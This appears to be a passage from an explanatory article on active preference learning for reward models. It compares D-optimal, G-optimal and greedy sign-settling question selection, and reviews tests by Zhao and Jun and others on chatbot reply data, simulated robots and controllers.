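Many methods for language models avoid the problem by *freezing* the network. A trained language model turns each reply into a long list of numbers, and the learner fits only a linear cost to those numbers. Each comparison then has a feature difference, as it did for the routes, but the features no longer have names.

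*ActiveDPO* (2025) criticises this compromise. It argues that methods with theoretical guarantees are of limited use for the complex reward functions behind people's judgements, because they either assume a linear reward or choose the data without using the language model itself.

With a linear cost, the learner can summarise what its questions have revealed in an *information matrix*:

H = Σ p(1 − p) × z zᵀ

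Here z is the column vector of feature differences between the two options in a comparison, and p is the probability that the person chooses the first option. The factor p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 for an exact tie to 0.05 for a cost difference of 3, because a more predictable answer provides less information. For any pair with feature difference z, the standard error of the estimated cost difference is roughly √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z).

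The weights that fit the answers reasonably well form an ellipsoid. *D-optimal design* chooses questions to minimise its volume, while *G-optimal design* minimises the largest standard error of any pair in the pool. Suppose one set of questions leaves an ellipse with half-axes of 4 and 1, and another leaves one with half-axes of 2.5 and 2. D-optimal design selects the first set because its ellipse has the smaller area. If the pool contains pairs in every direction, G-optimal design selects the second set because its largest uncertainty is 2.5 instead of 4.

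Kiefer and Wolfowitz showed in 1960 that the two criteria lead to the same ideal mix of questions in ordinary linear regression. With comparisons, the criteria can differ because D-optimal design also favours pairs whose answers are hard to predict. Once the remaining uncertainty is small, choosing one question at a time by D-optimality ranks questions almost the same way as information gain does.

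### Does the interval include zero?

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Nearly Optimal Active Preference Learning and Its Application to LLM Alignment*, argue that both criteria waste questions if the goal is to predict which reply the person prefers. That prediction depends only on the sign of the cost difference. If the confidence interval for the difference runs from 1 to 5, every value in it is positive, so narrowing the interval wouldn't change the prediction.

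They define a pair's *remaining uncertainty* as the amount by which its interval must shrink to exclude zero:

remaining uncertainty = half-width of the interval − |estimated cost difference|

Their greedy rule asks about the pair with the highest value. The following example has four pairs.

| Pair | Estimated cost difference | Half-width | Interval | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
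| A | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 to 5.0 | −1.0 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.6 to 1.0 | **0.6** |
| C | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 to 0.4 | 0.2 |
| D | −1.5 | 1.8 | −3.3 to 0.3 | 0.3 |

A rule based only on interval width picks pair A, whose sign is already clear. Uncertainty sampling picks C, because its estimate is closest to zero. A D-optimal rule based on the current estimates picks D, where the interval is wide and the answer is still somewhat unpredictable. The greedy rule picks B, the pair furthest from being settled.

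### What the guarantee covers

Zhao and Jun prove their main guarantee for a more elaborate algorithm. It starts from the ideal share λ of the questions that each pair should receive if the learner already knew the true cost differences:

minimise over λ: max over z of √(zᵀ H(λ)⁻¹ z) / |cost difference of z|

Unlike G-optimal design, this criterion divides each pair's standard error by its cost difference, so a pair with a large difference can keep a large standard error. Standard errors fall with the square root of the number of answers, so a pair with one-tenth the cost difference of another needs about 100 times as many answers, unless other pairs provide information about it.

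The learner doesn't know the true differences, so the algorithm estimates them in rounds:

1. Ask a first set of questions chosen by G-optimal design.
2. Set a precision target and ask enough questions to reach it for every pair whose sign is still unclear.
3. Drop the pairs whose estimated cost difference exceeds the target.
4. Halve the target and repeat until no pairs are left.
5. Ask all the questions from these rounds again and fit the final weights to the new answers.

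The last step is necessary because the formula for the intervals assumes that the questions didn't depend on the answers. The greedy rule breaks this assumption, so its intervals are only a guide.

Let ρ* be the square of the design objective's smallest possible value. The main term of Zhao and Jun's upper bound is proportional to ρ*, up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that any equally reliable method needs at least a constant times ρ* answers on average, where the constant depends on how predictable the answers are. Both bounds assume that the linear model is correct and that the person's errors follow the Bradley-Terry model.

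The upper bound has other terms that don't appear in the lower bound. For 100 pairs with 15 features, 95% confidence and cost differences of up to 1, the formula for the first step alone requires more than six million answers. Zhao and Jun used 75 in a simulation of that size. "Nearly optimal" therefore describes how the main term grows, and the guarantee doesn't apply to the practical version.

### The price of settling near-ties

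The design objective gives every pair equal weight, however little the person cares about the difference. Suppose each of the ten pairs in a pool depends on a different feature. Nine have a cost difference of 1, so the person picks the lower-cost reply 73% of the time. The tenth has a difference of 0.1, so she picks the lower-cost reply only 52.5% of the time.

Zhao and Jun's lower bound implies that a method needs at least 1,870 answers on average to get all ten signs right with 95% confidence. The bound for the other nine pairs alone is 172. The near-tie therefore accounts for about 90% of the answers, although choosing the wrong reply in that pair is only a tenth as bad for the person as a mistake on any other pair.

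This task takes many answers, but the greedy rule can do it with far fewer than the alternatives. Zhao and Jun prove that with d pairs of this kind and a near-tie of size ε, the greedy rule needs on the order of d + 1/ε² answers, while the G-optimal rule needs d/ε². With ten pairs and ε = 0.1, their stopping condition implies that the G-optimal rule needs about 11 times as many answers as the greedy rule. Asking about every pair equally often, as random selection roughly does, needs about nine times as many as the greedy rule. If all ten cost differences were 1, the three approaches would need about the same number. The greedy rule's advantage therefore depends on a pool that mixes easy and hard pairs, and on a designer who wants to settle the hard ones.

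Zhao and Jun defend this goal by pointing out that a reward model has to do more than identify the best reply. A model that can do that but can't distinguish the second-best of three replies from the third may still guide training poorly. This is a good reason to look beyond the best reply, but it doesn't justify spending most of the budget on replies that the person likes almost equally.

Some near-ties are still worth asking about. If one reply is more accurate and the other more polite, the two advantages may nearly cancel out even though the replies' features differ greatly. The person's answers then show how she weighs accuracy against politeness, which helps predict her other choices. Answers about two nearly identical replies give little information beyond that pair.

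### Tests on language-model data

Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule against random selection and four other methods on three public datasets of compared chatbot replies. They kept the language model, Gemma 2, frozen and trained only the linear part. The learner chose 50 comparisons at a time, and the researchers averaged the results over 50 runs.

On UltraFeedback and Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless replies, the greedy rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than all five alternatives. On Nectar, it was clearly ahead at first, but uncertainty sampling caught up. D-optimal design did well early but then improved little, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and improved later. Zhao and Jun say that D-optimal design stalls because it ignores the answers, but their formula for it includes the current estimates.

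In these tests, the learner received the single label already recorded for each pair, so it couldn't collect the repeated, independent answers needed to settle a near-tie. The accuracy measure also relies on single recorded labels. If the person prefers one reply only 52.5% of the time, a model that correctly predicts which reply the person prefers will match the label only 52.5% of the time, barely better than chance.

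A second test is closer to how developers use reward models. For each of 1,000 new prompts, another language model wrote eight replies and the learned reward model picked one. Two larger reward models then scored the chosen replies. Zhao and Jun report their method's gain over a competing method as a percentage of the competing method's gain over picking a reply at random. If a random reply scores 10, the competing method's choice scores 12 and their method's choice scores 12.1, the relative improvement is 5%.

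The greedy rule scored higher on average than all five alternatives, including randomly chosen training comparisons, with both judges and at all three budgets. But some of the confidence intervals included zero, so not every advantage is statistically clear. The lead over D-optimal design was among the smaller ones. The judges were themselves reward models, so this test doesn't show whether people would prefer the chosen replies.

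The researchers tested the more elaborate algorithm on artificial data with 100 pairs and 15 features. Simulated people chose the preferred option 65–73% of the time in the 60 easy pairs, but only 51–52% of the time in the other 40. After both 10,048 and 20,000 answers, the algorithm had settled which option was preferred for more pairs than any of the five alternatives had.

Uncertainty sampling did far worse than the rest because it concentrated on the hard pairs. The feature differences of these pairs were short and, apart from their common cost component, all lay along one direction, so the answers gave little information about the easy pairs. This pool suits the algorithm well, and the measure of success was the condition that the algorithm tries to meet. About 100 answers per pair is far more than a developer would normally collect.

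### Robots and controllers

Work on robots and controllers faces the same trade-off between asking about uncertain pairs and asking about useful ones. El Hasnaouy, Krupa and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning MPC Objective Functions from Preferences*, study controllers that repeatedly plan a short way ahead by minimising a cost. The learner chooses comparisons between two recorded movements from the same starting point, using the score

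(0.5 − |p − 0.5|) × (distance from earlier pairs + distance between the two movements)

where p is the predicted probability of choosing the first movement. The first factor is highest for two identical movements, the flaw already seen in volume removal. Adding the distance between the movements reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose two pairs are both at a distance of 4 from the earlier pairs. If one consists of identical movements, its score is 0.5 × 4 = 2. The other has a distance of 2 between its movements and p = 0.7, so it scores only 0.3 × 6 = 1.8, although its answer would be more useful.

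A second strategy creates new comparisons. It picks a starting point far from the earlier ones and compares the movement produced by the latest learned controller with one from a randomly chosen earlier controller. El Hasnaouy and colleagues tested both strategies on a simulated system of oscillating masses and report that the strategies matched the stated preferences with fewer comparisons than random selection. Their earlier method, without active selection, needed hundreds of comparisons before its controller outperformed the controllers that had produced the examples.

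In *UBP2*, Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026) also choose which experiences the robot collects. Their planner simulates many sequences of actions and scores each one by its predicted reward plus a bonus for uncertainty about the reward, the robot's surroundings and the long-term value of its position. The learner then searches everything the robot has done for pairs to compare that have both high predicted reward and high uncertainty.

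This method deliberately neglects differences between bad behaviours, while Zhao and Jun's design objective would try to learn them. It succeeded earlier than the competing methods in most of the simulated robot-arm tasks, with answers calculated from the true reward. Part of this advantage may come from better exploration rather than better questions.

### When random questions do about as well

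Zhou and Biyik ran the most direct test for neural networks. They tried five ways of estimating uncertainty, with both random and chosen comparisons, on 12 simulated tasks that included walking robots, a robot hand and mazes. In each task the learner asked 60 questions, and the answers followed the Bradley-Terry model.

In most tasks, PreferenceEKF with chosen comparisons predicted the answers best and learned fastest. But averaged over all tasks, PreferenceEKF with random comparisons also did at least as well as the other four methods. Some of its advantage therefore comes from how it learns from answers rather than how it chooses comparisons.

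The rule for choosing comparisons also mattered. Comparisons chosen by information gain did at least as well as random ones with all five methods, while those chosen by ensemble disagreement or uncertainty sampling did worse than random with at least one method. Information gain gives near-ties a low score, but its choices are only as good as the sampled networks' representation of the real uncertainty.

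Better predictions also didn't lead to clearly better behaviour. When Zhou and Biyik trained simulated robots on the learned rewards, the robots performed similarly across all the active methods, and as well as or slightly worse than robots trained on the true reward. If a rough reward model is enough for the task, a more accurate one can't improve behaviour much. In another test, with answers from many real people, none of the five methods predicted the answers well. Zhou and Biyik attribute this to differences between the annotators, which a method designed for one person's preferences can't represent.

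The studies also differ in batch size, since Zhou and Biyik's learner updated after every answer and Zhao and Jun's after every 50. A developer who orders all the labels at once can't use earlier answers to choose later questions, so the greedy rule and uncertainty sampling lose their main advantage. D-optimal design can still spread the questions over different features, because one version of it needs only the feature differences. Its strong start in Zhao and Jun's tests suggests that it would suit a single large order, while the greedy rule becomes more useful when there are several rounds.

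All of these results come from researchers testing their own methods, and none involves choosing comparisons while retraining a full language model. Zhao and Jun froze the language model partly because retraining it can distort the features their analysis depends on. Zhou and Biyik say it is unclear whether their method would work for reward models of that size. A developer can test whether choosing comparisons helps on a small scale by buying labels for two equally large sets of comparisons, one random and one chosen, and training a reward model on each. If the language models trained with these two reward models write equally good replies, random selection is the better choice because it needs less computation.
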